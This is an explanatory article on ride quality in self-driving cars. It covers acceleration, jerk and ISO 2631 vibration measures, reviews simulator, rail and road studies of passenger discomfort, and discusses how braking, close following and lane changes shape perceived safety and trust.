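# Ride quality and passenger comfort in self-driving vehicles: effects on safety, trust and acceptance

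## What is ride quality in a self-driving car?

Ride quality is how smooth and comfortable a vehicle's motion is for the people inside it. For most of the car's history, the phrase referred more narrowly to how well a vehicle insulated its occupants from bumps and corrugations in the road. Engineers worked on it through springs, shock absorbers, tyres and seats, but they had to balance comfort against control, because suspension soft enough to absorb a rough surface also lets the body lean in corners. Devriendt et al. describe this older focus on suspension, tyres and seat ergonomics, and note that recent research on automated driving also covers motion sickness, loss of control, predictability and trust.

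Ride quality in a self-driving car includes driving style because passengers feel braking, acceleration and steering as well as the road surface. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025) describes the disturbances from these manoeuvres as low in frequency and large in magnitude, which means long pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. Better shock absorbers cannot make up for late braking. In an ordinary car, driving style depends on the driver, and the manufacturer can do little about it. A self-driving car is instead controlled by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives the vehicle without a human driver's continuous control. Part of that software, the planner, sets the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. How early the car brakes, how sharply it changes lane and how much room it leaves behind a lorry are therefore design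 decisions.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

The car industry sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. For ride quality, the only distinction that matters much is whether a person in the car must supervise the driving. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) defines a Level 2 car as one that controls both steering and speed but requires the driver to remain in control at all times. Such systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, are usually called driver assistance. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself completely under some conditions, and nobody inside has to pay attention to the road. Robotaxis, self-driving vehicles that carry paying passengers, are Level 4.

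A driver who dislikes how a Level 2 driver-assistance system brakes can press a pedal or switch the system off, but a robotaxi passenger can do neither. Findings about people supervising driver assistance may therefore not hold for robotaxi passengers, even when the two vehicles move identically.

### Speed, acceleration and jerk

Acceleration is the rate at which a car's velocity (its speed and direction) changes, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). It includes slowing down and turning as well as speeding up. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in metres per second cubed (m/s³). When a car speeds up, passengers feel acceleration as a steady push into the seat and jerk as the jolt when that push begins.

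Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) explain in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* that the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear, responds more to changes in speed than to constant speed. This is why passengers can easily drink coffee and read a newspaper on a fast train but may find both difficult in a slow taxi that keeps braking and accelerating.

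Ride quality also depends on the direction of the motion. Longitudinal motion runs along the length of the car, as in braking and pulling away. Lateral motion runs from side to side, as in a lane change, which pushes the occupants one way and then the other. Yaw is the rotation of the car about a vertical axis, which turns its nose to the left or right. A bend produces both lateral acceleration and yaw. At a constant 50 km/h round a curve with a radius of 100 m, the lateral acceleration is about 1.9 m/s² and the car yaws at about 8 degrees per second. At 70 km/h the lateral acceleration nearly doubles, to 3.8 m/s², because it grows with the square of the speed.

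Braking gives the clearest worked example. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. If it brakes at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v*, it stops in a time of *v*/*a* and a distance of *v*²/2*a*:

| Deceleration | Time to stop | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 6.9 s | 48 m |
| 4 m/s² | 3.5 s | 24 m |

Doubling the deceleration from a given speed halves both the stopping time and the stopping distance. The car can make the gentler stop if its planner detects a red light 60 m away, but not if it detects the light at 30 m.

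These figures ignore the time braking takes to build up, which depends on jerk. Reaching 4 m/s² in one second means a jerk of 4 m/s³, while reaching it in 0.4 s means 10 m/s³, a much more abrupt onset for the same final deceleration. With the build-up included, the stop takes about 31 m at the lower jerk and about 27 m at the higher, a difference of most of a car's length.

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of everyday driving in which the 99th percentile of acceleration events was 2.85 m/s², and reports an equivalent figure of 2.2 m/s² from its own recordings in The Hague. An acceleration of 2 m/s² is therefore firm but normal, while most passengers rarely experience 4 m/s². Researchers and companies often count "hard braking", meaning deceleration above a stated threshold, but their thresholds differ, so a count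 can't be interpreted without knowing which threshold was used.

A reliable figure for jerk is harder to give. The same study of everyday driving reported a 99th percentile of 2.6 m/s³, but its researchers had first smoothed the acceleration over a one-second window. De Winkel and colleagues suspect that such smoothing removes brief jerks that people would have found uncomfortable, so they tested jerks of up to 15 m/s³ in their simulator. Two published jerk figures are comparable only if the researchers filtered their data in the same way, and often they did not.

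De Winkel and colleagues also distinguish the motions of driving from two older topics in comfort research. Prolonged slow motion can cause motion sickness, and prolonged fast vibration interferes with tasks and can contribute to back pain. Braking, accelerating, changing lanes and taking curves produce short pulses of acceleration, which cause immediate discomfort that depends partly on their direction. Of the three, a planner controls these pulses most directly, though repeatedly speeding up and slowing down also adds to the slow motion that can cause sickness.

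### Comfort, perceived safety, trust and acceptance

A smooth ride can still be unpleasant. A car that follows a lorry at a steady 100 km/h with ten metres between them has zero acceleration and jerk, but most people in the passenger seat would hate it. *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun* (Ittner, Mühlbacher and Weisswange, 2020) cites a 2013 German survey in which 76% of participants named fast driving and close following as causes of discomfort in the front passenger seat.

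Comfort has a psychological side as well as a physical one. Peng and colleagues define it as "the absence of negative states and the presence of ease". They developed this definition after taking 27 people aged over 60 around a 7 km loop in Delft, in the Netherlands, in a van that the participants believed was driving itself. In this setup, known as a Wizard-of-Oz study, a human driver hidden behind a screen drove the van, with instructions to brake gently and keep large distances. Nine of the 27 described both comfort and discomfort, for instance calling the trip comfortable overall even though the van bounced over speed bumps. Because a careful human did the driving, the interviews are evidence of how people feel when they think a machine is in charge, but not of how well any real planner drives.

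Engineers who test planners in simulation need a measure that is easy to compute, so they use a comfort score, the part of a benchmark result that checks acceleration, jerk and turning against fixed limits. A car driving ten metres behind a lorry can pass because the score doesn't check following distance.

Perceived safety is how safe a passenger feels, whatever the measured risk. Measured safety is the number of crashes and injuries over a known distance. A full record would include non-collision injuries, which the vehicle's motion causes to someone inside it without the vehicle hitting anything, such as injuries from a fall during sudden braking. Perceived and measured safety can differ in either direction. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, note that people may perceive a completely safe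 manoeuvre as dangerous if it is unusual and the vehicle has not made clear what it is going to do. A passenger could also feel safe when in danger, for example by dozing through a smooth approach to a junction where the car has failed to detect a cyclist.

Trust is a passenger's willingness to rely on the vehicle when something is at stake. In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish trust, which bears on what a person does, from comfort, which is a feeling of well-being. They measured each separately during automated drives in a simulator with 31 participants. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after individual events, such as a pedestrian crossing or a truck overtaking, and squeezed a hand-held lever to indicate discomfort continuously. The simulator was stationary, so the lever readings don't include responses to physical braking or cornering. A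 fair amount of research on comfort in self-driving cars has this gap.

Acceptance means willingness to use the vehicle, or actual use of it. Willingness is easy to ask about, but the wording of the question matters a good deal. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked American drivers which level of automation they would be "most comfortable with" owning. Their answers measure a preference for adoption, not jerk. The foundation asked separately which level would feel safest and how much drivers trusted each level to make a crash less likely. Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

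That fall contrasts with the crash record. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that over about 271 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its vehicles had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 3 instead of 58. These are the company's own calculations, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the vehicles keep to pre-mapped urban roads. The gap is still large, but public attitudes don't reflect it. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

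Batur and Pendyala report that only about one in fourteen of the 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had ever taken a self-driving ride. Most people who distrust robotaxis have therefore never ridden in one, so it would be a mistake to blame this unease on rough rides.

### From driver to passenger

The same motion feels different to someone who has handed over the wheel. *In the Passenger Seat* (Elbanhawi, Simic and Jazar, 2015) calls this change a "loss of driver controllability" and argues that it requires comfort criteria to be reassessed. Passengers of human drivers also lack control. Of the 119 people who answered an online questionnaire by Ittner and colleagues, 88% reported discomfort as a front-seat passenger with a human driving, and in 24 follow-up interviews people described feeling exposed when the driver went fast or followed closely.

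Ittner and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. A driver compares the current speed and gap with the speed and gap they would like, corrects any difference with the pedals or the wheel, and checks again. A front-seat passenger makes the same comparison but cannot correct the difference. Ittner and colleagues draw on stress research, which holds that people tend to deal with a problem directly when they can change the situation, and otherwise manage their own emotions, for example by looking away or telling themselves that it will be fine. The passenger also has poorer information, because the speedometer faces the driver and the passenger cannot tell how far the brake pedal is pressed until the car slows.

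Passengers also lose some of their ability to predict the car's movements, which affects them physically. A passenger looking at a phone can't brace for braking as a driver can, because they notice it only when they feel the push. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring user comfort in automated driving*, add that people without active control may struggle to anticipate manoeuvres, and that they can get carsick when their eyes are on a book or a screen while their inner ear senses movement.

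In the Delft interviews, passengers' comfort depended partly on whether they could tell what the van would do next. One participant kept wondering whether it was stopping for a red light or about to turn. Another said, "My comfort is less because I have to pay attention." Participants who knew the streets felt better because they could guess what was coming. Some wanted to see the speed, one missed the sound of the indicator, and several wanted a way to intervene. A few said they "had to" trust the van because they could not take over, so a completed ride may not be proof of trust. The supposed safety driver in front also reassured many participants, but a robotaxi does not have one.

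Sirgabsou and colleagues propose a framework for assessing psychological risk that includes perceived control and predictability, trust, and "perceived support", by which they mean explanations, warnings and help when something goes wrong. They illustrate the framework with a single scenario, so it does not establish how much each component matters. It does suggest that telling passengers what the vehicle is about to do and why could reduce psychological risk without changing the car's motion.

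Explanation matters most when the car brakes and the passenger can see no reason. The automated driving system may have detected a pedestrian behind a parked van, or it may be braking for a hazard that does not exist or does not require braking. Engineers call the second case unnecessary braking, and drivers usually call it phantom braking. Unless the pedestrian steps out, the passenger cannot tell which it was.

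## Which movements do passengers find uncomfortable?

In laboratory tests, people dislike strong accelerations, and they dislike a sideways push more than a forward push of the same size. The effect of jerk is much less clear. In one careful experiment, most of the people who responded to jerk preferred the pulses with more of it. Published comfort limits differ, partly because researchers have tested different people in different seats and filtered their data differently.

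### The ISO 2631 method

*Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997) is the first part of ISO 2631, the International Organization for Standardization's standards on how vibration affects the human body. It describes how to turn a recording of acceleration into a single number.

The engineer first places accelerometers where vibration enters a seated person's body, at the seat cushion, the backrest and the floor. A filter then adjusts the recording, because people are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Frequency is the number of back-and-forth cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and for comfort the standard covers 0.5 to 80 Hz. The standard defines separate filters, called frequency weightings, for different directions and points of contact. The one for horizontal motion at the seat, *W*<sub>d</sub>, gives the most weight to roughly 0.5 to 2 Hz and progressively less to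 higher frequencies.

Next comes the root-mean-square (r.m.s.) acceleration, a kind of average in which strong accelerations count for more than weak ones. The engineer squares the weighted acceleration *a*<sub>w</sub> at every moment, averages the squares over the measurement time *T*, and takes the square root:

r.m.s. acceleration = √[(1/*T*) ∫ *a*<sub>w</sub>(*t*)² d*t*]

Squaring stops a push to the left and a push to the right from cancelling out. To get a total across directions, engineers add the squares of the separate values and take the square root.

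An annex to the standard gives approximate descriptions for the result, which Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, reproduce:

| Weighted r.m.s. acceleration | Description |
|---|---|
| below 0.315 m/s² | not uncomfortable |
| 0.315–0.63 m/s² | a little uncomfortable |
| 0.5–1.0 m/s² | fairly uncomfortable |
| 0.8–1.6 m/s² | uncomfortable |
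| 1.25–2.5 m/s² | very uncomfortable |
| above 2.0 m/s² | extremely uncomfortable |

The bands overlap, so 0.9 m/s² is both "fairly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable". They are guidance, and the standard contains no limits that a vehicle has to meet.

Averaging suits continuous vibration, such as the shaking of a bus floor, but is awkward for a single stop or lane change. Suppose a car brakes once at 2 m/s² for two seconds and otherwise moves perfectly smoothly. Without frequency weighting, its r.m.s. acceleration is 0.12 m/s² over a ten-minute ride, 0.89 m/s² over ten seconds, and 2 m/s² over the braking alone. The same event can count as "not uncomfortable" or "very uncomfortable", depending on the period the engineer chooses to average over.

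ISO anticipated part of this problem. Its check is the crest factor, the highest peak of the weighted acceleration divided by the r.m.s. value, and it considers the basic method normally sufficient up to a crest factor of 9. The ten-minute ride above has a crest factor of about 17, so the engineer should also report one of two other measures:

- The running r.m.s. repeats the calculation over a short moving window, so a long quiet journey can't dilute a jolt.
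- The fourth-power vibration dose value adds up the fourth power of the acceleration over time and takes the fourth root. Doubling the acceleration then counts for as much as making the vibration last sixteen times as long.

The check can miss the same braking in a short recording, because its crest factor over ten seconds is only 2.2. ISO warns that the basic method may understate discomfort from occasional shocks even when the crest factor is below 9. It also notes that measuring random vibration accurately down to 0.5 Hz takes nearly four minutes of recording, far longer than a lane change lasts.

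The 0.5 Hz lower limit is also a problem. The 6.9-second stop from 50 km/h in the earlier example is essentially one long push, with little motion at 0.5 Hz or above, so the weighting removes most of it and keeps mainly the beginning and end. Below 0.5 Hz, the standard covers only motion sickness.

Manzour and colleagues' simulations show how little the ISO figure can change when braking becomes much gentler. Another car merges into the path of a self-driving car, which either reacts late and crashes or predicts the merge and brakes about 2.5 seconds sooner. They compared the two responses over the three seconds before the crash. Early braking cut the peak deceleration from 6.4 to 4.4 m/s² and the peak jerk from 11.9 to 4.1 m/s³, but the ISO figure fell only from 1.52 to 1.42 m/s². Both values lie where "uncomfortable" and "very uncomfortable" overlap. The early braking was gentler but took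 up more of the three seconds, which raised its r.m.s. value. Passengers would probably not rate the two responses as nearly equal, but the simulations did not include passengers.

A third version of the car changed lane instead of braking and scored 0.53 m/s². This is higher than its unweighted figure of 0.45, even though *W*<sub>d</sub> barely amplifies any frequency. The filter was probably still responding to motion from before the three seconds began, which is another problem with using the method on such short events. Manzour and colleagues call their ISO results indicative.

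### Rating single pulses in a simulator

De Winkel and colleagues tested how uncomfortable people find short pulses of motion. The 23 participants were university staff and students with an average age of 29. Each sat in the driver's seat of the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform, with their eyes closed and their hands in their lap. After each pulse, they rated their discomfort relative to an average pulse, which counted as 100, so a motion that felt twice as bad scored 200. At the end, they matched their numbers to seven labels from "Excellent" to "Terrible", and the researchers used these matches to convert all the ratings to a common scale from 1 to 7.

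In each pulse, the platform pushed the person one way and then equally hard the other way until it came to rest, so a forward pulse was a short surge followed by a short brake. The acceleration followed either a sine wave or a triangle wave. The researchers wanted to test six peak accelerations, from 0.4 to 2 m/s², with six peak jerks, from 0.5 to 15 m/s³, in both shapes, which made 72 combinations. But the platform could move only 0.51 m from its centre and no faster than 0.81 m/s, so only 34 were possible. Each participant felt those 34 forwards, backwards, to the left and to the right, for a total of 136 pulses.

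Peak acceleration affected discomfort most, and discomfort rose with it for 22 of the 23 participants. In the researchers' model of all participants' ratings, an extra 1 m/s² added about 2.3 points on the seven-point scale for forward sine pulses and about 3.0 points for sideways pulses. Backward pulses were in between, but participants differed, with 12 finding them less comfortable than forward pulses and 6 finding them more comfortable. The researchers had expected forward pulses to be the least uncomfortable because the seat supports the body best when it pushes from behind.

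From a second model, de Winkel and colleagues estimated the highest acceleration that would still earn each label, for a sine pulse with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³:

| Label | Forwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 m/s² | 0.03 m/s² |
| Very good | 0.56 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² |
| Good | 0.89 m/s² | 0.64 m/s² |
| So-so | 1.23 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Bad | 1.89 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Very bad | 2.12 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

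The limits are 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pulses than for forward ones. Triangular pulses, which spend less time near their peak, receive the same labels at accelerations 0.26 m/s² higher. The researchers suggest "So-so" as the boundary of acceptable acceleration.

These figures are strict, since few people would call an ordinary stop at a little over 2 m/s² terrible. The participants couldn't anticipate the movements, and several said afterwards that the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable. The forward limit for "Very bad" is an extrapolation, because it is slightly above the strongest pulse in the experiment. The table is more useful for comparing directions than for setting a maximum braking rate.

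De Winkel and colleagues also used the experiment to test how well the ISO vibration method and other models predicted each participant's ratings. The ISO method had a median R², the share of variation explained, of 0.24. A model of how the inner ear and brain register acceleration reached 0.64. A method for shocks, from another part of ISO 2631, reached 0.61. It estimates how the spine responds to a jolt and raises each peak to the sixth power, so the largest peak dominates. The researchers' own model did best, with 0.75, but it had an advantage because it could also use jerk, direction and pulse shape.

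The two better existing models closely track peak acceleration, but the ISO vibration method doesn't. De Winkel and colleagues conclude that the ISO method is unsuitable for predicting comfort during the short pulses of car travel. That seems right, and it suggests that an engineer who can use only one number should choose peak acceleration.

### Why higher jerk felt better

On average, discomfort fell slightly as jerk increased, although De Winkel and colleagues had expected it to rise. An extra 10 m/s³ of jerk lowered the discomfort rating by about half a point, roughly as much as reducing the peak acceleration by 0.23 m/s². Individual responses varied. Twelve people rated the higher-jerk pulses as more comfortable, six rated them as less comfortable, and jerk made no clear difference for the other five. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain these differences.

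The paper's abstract seems to contradict itself. It reports that shorter pulses were more comfortable, but also that discomfort decreased as pulses became longer. The second statement is almost certainly a slip, because discomfort fell as frequency rose in the results, and higher-frequency pulses are shorter. The clearest difference was that participants found the slowest pulses, which lasted about 1.3 seconds or more, worse than most of the others after the researchers adjusted for peak acceleration.

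Jerk and duration are tied together in this kind of pulse. A sine pulse with peak acceleration *A* and frequency *f* has a peak jerk of 2π*fA*, and during its first half the speed changes by *A*/(π*f*). With a peak of 2 m/s², this gives:

| Frequency | Duration | Peak jerk | Speed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 1 s | 12.6 m/s³ | 0.64 m/s |
| 0.5 Hz | 2 s | 6.3 m/s³ | 1.27 m/s |

Both pulses have the same peak acceleration. The 1 Hz pulse has twice the jerk, but it lasts half as long and changes the person's speed by half as much. If people prefer it, that may be only because it ends sooner. Some participants said afterwards that the sharpest pulses were too brief to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick.

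The simulator could not have tested this directly, because its platform could not move fast enough to produce the 0.5 Hz pulse in the table. By the same calculation, the only sine pulse with a 2 m/s² peak that it could produce had the highest jerk, 15 m/s³. The low jerks occurred only with mild accelerations. The experiment therefore did not directly compare a strong acceleration that builds up gradually with an equally strong one that arrives suddenly, which is the comparison designers of braking software would find most useful.

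In real braking, higher jerk shortens the push much less, because the car has to lose a fixed amount of speed. In the earlier example of a stop from 50 km/h at 4 m/s², raising the jerk at the start two and a half times, from 4 to 10 m/s³, shortens the stop by only 8%, from about 4.0 to 3.7 seconds. De Winkel and colleagues did not test the almost instant onset of abrupt braking, and they accept that higher jerk might make it worse. Their results are a reason not to judge a very brief movement by its peak jerk alone, but relaxing a jerk limit for braking would need other evidence.

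Su and Jia (2025), in *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an experiment by Bellem and colleagues in which stronger sideways jerk at the start of a lane change made it more comfortable. They suggest that passengers may take the early movement as a sign that the car is acting in good time.

### Limits from trains and trams

Much of the older research concerns public transport, where some passengers stand. *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (Hoberock, 1976) reviewed eleven studies of starting and stopping. Most found steady accelerations of 0.11 to 0.15 g (about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s²) acceptable. Hoberock thought that jerk above 0.30 g per second (2.9 m/s³) was unlikely to be acceptable, but warned that the studies differed too much to justify any particular combination of acceleration and jerk.

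Standing passengers risk falling as well as discomfort. In the 1930s, Hirshfeld asked 110 people aged 11 to 78 to stand in a small car on a smooth track, and recorded when they moved a foot or grabbed a rail. On average, unsupported people lost their balance at an acceleration of 1.6 m/s² when facing forwards and 1.3 m/s² when facing backwards, while those holding a vertical pole lost it at 2.7 m/s².

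Higher jerk also helped people keep their balance, up to a point. At an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², they stayed balanced in 42% of tests at the lowest of the three jerks in Hoberock's summary and in 70% at the highest, about 2 m/s³. Hirshfeld attributed this to people noticing a brisk start and bracing for it, whereas a very gradual one catches them relaxed. In separate tests with a jerk of 3 m/s³ or more, nobody stayed balanced even at 1.1 m/s². Hirshfeld used different people for different tests, so the percentages are rough, but the reversal at 3 m/s³ and above is large.

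The Swedish rail research that de Winkel and colleagues review found a similar order of tolerance. Andersson and Nilstam reported in 1984 that walking passengers tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, standing passengers somewhat more, and seated passengers the most. In Förstberg's later study of single sideways movements on trains, 20% of passengers reported discomfort at an acceleration of 0.84 m/s², and 50% at 1.18 m/s². The boundary for "So-so" sideways pulses in the Delft simulator, 0.98 m/s², is between these two values.

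People in cars seem to accept much harder braking. In one study in Hoberock's survey, eight department heads and their assistants at a General Motors test track rated stops from 70 mph (113 km/h) and found an average deceleration of 2.6 m/s² comfortable. The simulator participants would have called that terrible. But these raters worked for a carmaker and were taking part in a braking test, so hard stops are unlikely to have surprised them. Drivers also exceed the public-transport limits when they do the braking themselves. Mortimer hid a recorder in a university pool car and found that 35% of 8,934 brake applications exceeded 1.5 m/s², although only 2.5% exceeded 2.9 m/s².

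Being prepared may explain some of the gap. In *Acceleration and Comfort in Public Ground Transportation*, Gebhard (1970) considered preparedness crucial to how much acceleration passengers will accept. Gebhard's example was an airliner's take-off, which can reach about 5 m/s² without discomfort to people who are seated and expecting it. Expectations of the service may matter too. In its standard for rail and other guided vehicles, ISO (2001) notes that passengers judge comfort partly by the class of travel they have paid for.

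Japanese railway researchers found that people disagree far more about jerk than about acceleration. Matsui collected about 7,000 ratings from roughly 40 male students on a braking train. For seated passengers facing forwards, the limit for normal braking was 1.9 m/s² based on the average rating. Allowing one standard deviation for more sensitive passengers lowered it to 1.4 m/s². The same adjustment lowered the jerk limit by a factor of four, from 11.8 to 2.9 m/s³. Any single jerk limit will therefore be stricter than many passengers need or too loose for a sizeable minority.

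The old research still influences driving software. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe three sets of limits on acceleration and jerk for simulated cars. The strictest comes from public-transport data on when passengers standing without support lose their balance, the middle one from thresholds for seated occupants, and the loosest from the extremes of human driving. They train their software with the two looser sets and show the strictest only for reference, which makes sense because people in cars are seated.

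An ISO standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, allows decelerations of up to 3.5 or 5 m/s² and braking jerks of up to 2.5 or 5 m/s³, depending on speed. De Winkel and colleagues point out that the standard gives no empirical basis for these limits.

### How filtering changes measured jerk

Förstberg's jerk thresholds look very low. Twenty per cent of passengers reported discomfort at 0.42 m/s³, one-seventh of the limit Hoberock suggested. Filtering could account for much of the difference, though the Swedish passengers may also have been more sensitive, and sideways motion is harder to tolerate.

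Researchers smooth acceleration data before calculating jerk because the calculation exaggerates noise from the sensor. Förstberg tried two combinations of filters on data from the same train rides. With the first, the thresholds were 0.84 m/s² for acceleration and 0.42 m/s³ for jerk. With the second, the acceleration threshold fell to 0.52 m/s², while the jerk threshold nearly tripled to 1.18 m/s³.

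The two sine pulses from earlier show how this happens. Suppose a researcher replaces the acceleration at each moment with its average over one second, as in the earlier study of everyday driving:

| Pulse (peak 2 m/s²) | Peak jerk before smoothing | Peak jerk after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 12.6 m/s³ | 2.0 m/s³ |
| 0.5 Hz | 6.3 m/s³ | 4.0 m/s³ |

After smoothing, the jerk at any moment is the acceleration at the end of the one-second window minus the acceleration at its start, divided by one second. The 1 Hz pulse is exactly as long as the window, so when one end of the window is at a peak of 2 m/s², the other is at zero, and the jerk can't exceed 2 m/s³. The 0.5 Hz pulse is twice as long, and its positive and negative peaks are one second apart, so they can fall at opposite ends of the window and produce a jerk of 4 m/s³.

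Smoothing therefore makes the sharper pulse appear to have less jerk than the gentler one. Both pulses would exceed a limit of 2.9 m/s³ in the original data, but only the gentler one would exceed it after smoothing.

### Whole journeys and real roads

A car journey combines many movements, and the passenger can usually see out. Su and Jia came closer to these conditions with a moving simulator that showed 27 journeys of three to five minutes each on city, motorway and rural roads. Their 20 participants pressed a button harder as they became more uncomfortable. For 15 of them, lane changes and turns were significantly more uncomfortable than movements in a straight line, which agrees with the results for single pulses.

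Passengers' view of the traffic also made a difference. Of the 12 participants who rated left and right lane changes differently, 11 found those to the right worse. They were sitting on the left of the car, where they could see less of the traffic on the right, so Su and Jia suspect that the discomfort came partly from uncertainty about the gap, which recordings of acceleration or jerk would not capture.

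The simulator's "gentle" driving style was also no more comfortable than its "aggressive" style, and participants preferred the "normal" style to both. The gentle style was slower and involved less overtaking, but its lane changes and turns were quicker than those of the normal style. Everyone experienced the journeys in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between styles. Even so, a car can drive slowly and still turn and change lanes abruptly.

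Tests on real roads involve real motion, but some have very few participants. In *Development of Smartphone Application for Evaluation of Passenger Comfort* (2019), five passengers marked when acceleration became uncomfortable while a driver covered the same stretch of road at different speeds. The developers set their app's threshold at 5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.75 m/s² along the phone's *y*-axis, presumably sideways. The second figure is close to the Swedish rail results. The first is more than twice the simulator's limit for "Very bad", and with only five passengers it's impossible to know whether the open view, the phone's sensor or a few unusually tolerant people made it so high.

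*Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes another small road study, with ten rides through San Francisco. Two passengers, one in the front and one behind the driver, rated their comfort from 1 to 10 during the rides. The sources of discomfort the researchers considered were unwanted body movement, as in sharp braking, and outside dangers, such as being too close to the car in front. They found that perceived risk was critical to passengers' comfort.

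## How do braking and lane changes affect trust and perceived safety?

Passengers feel less safe when a self-driving car approaches something quickly and brakes late, even if it stops in time. How risky the moment feels depends on the gap, the closing speed and the likely consequences of failing to stop, as well as how hard the car brakes. There is less evidence about trust, because most experiments measure discomfort or perceived risk over a few seconds and few check what passengers do afterwards.

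### Closing speed, distance and time

Researchers often describe how critical a situation is by its time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If the gap is 30 m and the car is closing it at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. Researchers also calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the object. For a closing speed Δ*v* and a gap *d*, with the object at a constant speed, the necessary braking is Δ*v*²/(2*d*), or 1.7 m/s² in this example. The two measures can rank situations differently, because doubling both the gap and the closing speed leaves the time to collision at 3 seconds but raises the necessary braking to 3.3 m/s².

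The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to separate the effect of abrupt braking from the effect of distance. Suppose two cars approach a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h and stop at the same line, one braking at a constant 2 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s²:

| Speed during the stop | Distance and time to collision at 2 m/s² | Distance and time to collision at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 48 m, 3.5 s | 24 m, 1.7 s |
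| 30 km/h | 17 m, 2.1 s | 9 m, 1.0 s |
| 10 km/h | 1.9 m, 0.7 s | 1.0 m, 0.3 s |

At any given speed, the car that brakes harder is half as far from the line and has half the time to collision. A passenger who dislikes its stop could be reacting to the force of the braking, how close the car is to the line, or both, and comparing the two stops won't show which.

Neither measure captures steady close following, because the closing speed is zero and the car doesn't need to brake. Yet in Su and Jia's moving simulator, close following was the manoeuvre most likely to cause discomfort. The odds that a participant was pressing the discomfort button were about 3.4 times as high during following as during acceleration, compared with 2.3 times for a lane change to the right and 2.0 times for a right turn. Eighteen of the 20 participants found following significantly worse than driving with no vehicle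 close ahead. They were presumably thinking about what would happen if the vehicle in front braked.

### Brief scares and sustained risk

Passengers can also judge a situation risky without feeling any motion. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people online videos of a self-driving car on a motorway. In each of the 105 scripted events, the car ahead braked hard, another vehicle merged and braked hard, another vehicle moved sideways as it merged, or the self-driving car joined the motorway. Participants watched each event as a series of six-second clips and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip, which produced 141,628 usable ratings.

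One rating per clip doesn't show how perceived risk changed during the clip, so the researchers estimated this. They assumed that each manoeuvre makes perceived risk rise quickly and then fall more slowly, and took the shape of this curve from a simulator study in which 25 people rated risk continuously with a handset. On nine simulator events they had held back for testing, the method's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10. All nine involved a vehicle merging and braking hard, so the method's accuracy is less certain for the other three kinds of event.

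The estimated curves show the difference between a brief scare and a long period of unease. In one clip, the self-driving car followed another closely throughout, and perceived risk stayed at 5.4. In another, the car ahead braked suddenly, and perceived risk rose to a peak of 5.1 and then fell, averaging only 2.8 over the clip. A rating of the worst moment would be nearly the same for both. He et al. asked only about the worst moment, so their data can't show which experience passengers would mind more by the end of a journey.

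They also trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements and examined which information it relied on. At medium levels of risk, closing speed, acceleration and the need to brake accounted for 58% of the network's reliance while risk was rising, compared with 43% while it was steady. As risk fell, the gap and the car's speed became more important again. Passengers could plausibly respond in this way, noticing that a gap is shrinking and then looking for signs that it is safe again. But the researchers had tied each rise to the scripted start of a manoeuvre, when closing speeds also change, so their method may have produced part of the pattern.

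*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, by Peng, Wei and colleagues, describes a 2022 simulator study by He and colleagues in which both the smallest gap and the time to collision affected perceived risk and trust when a vehicle merged or braked hard ahead. That study concerned Level 2 driver assistance, so its results may not carry over to robotaxis.

### Braking for a pedestrian

A moving-simulator experiment in Belgium comes closest to separating the effect of how braking feels from the effect of the situation in which it happens. For *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) recorded the motion of a real car on an airfield as a driver took a right-hand bend and then stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. The simulator reproduced this motion for 32 participants,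 and in half of the runs a pedestrian crossed in front of the car at the sign. Participants experienced each of the four combinations of driving style and pedestrian presence twice, continuously rating their comfort with a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

The pedestrian made no significant difference to the lowest comfort rating with the calm style, but roughly doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style. The car moved identically with and without the pedestrian, except that it waited longer when someone was crossing, so neither acceleration nor jerk can explain the extra discomfort. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute it to the worse consequences of failing to stop, which seems the most likely explanation.

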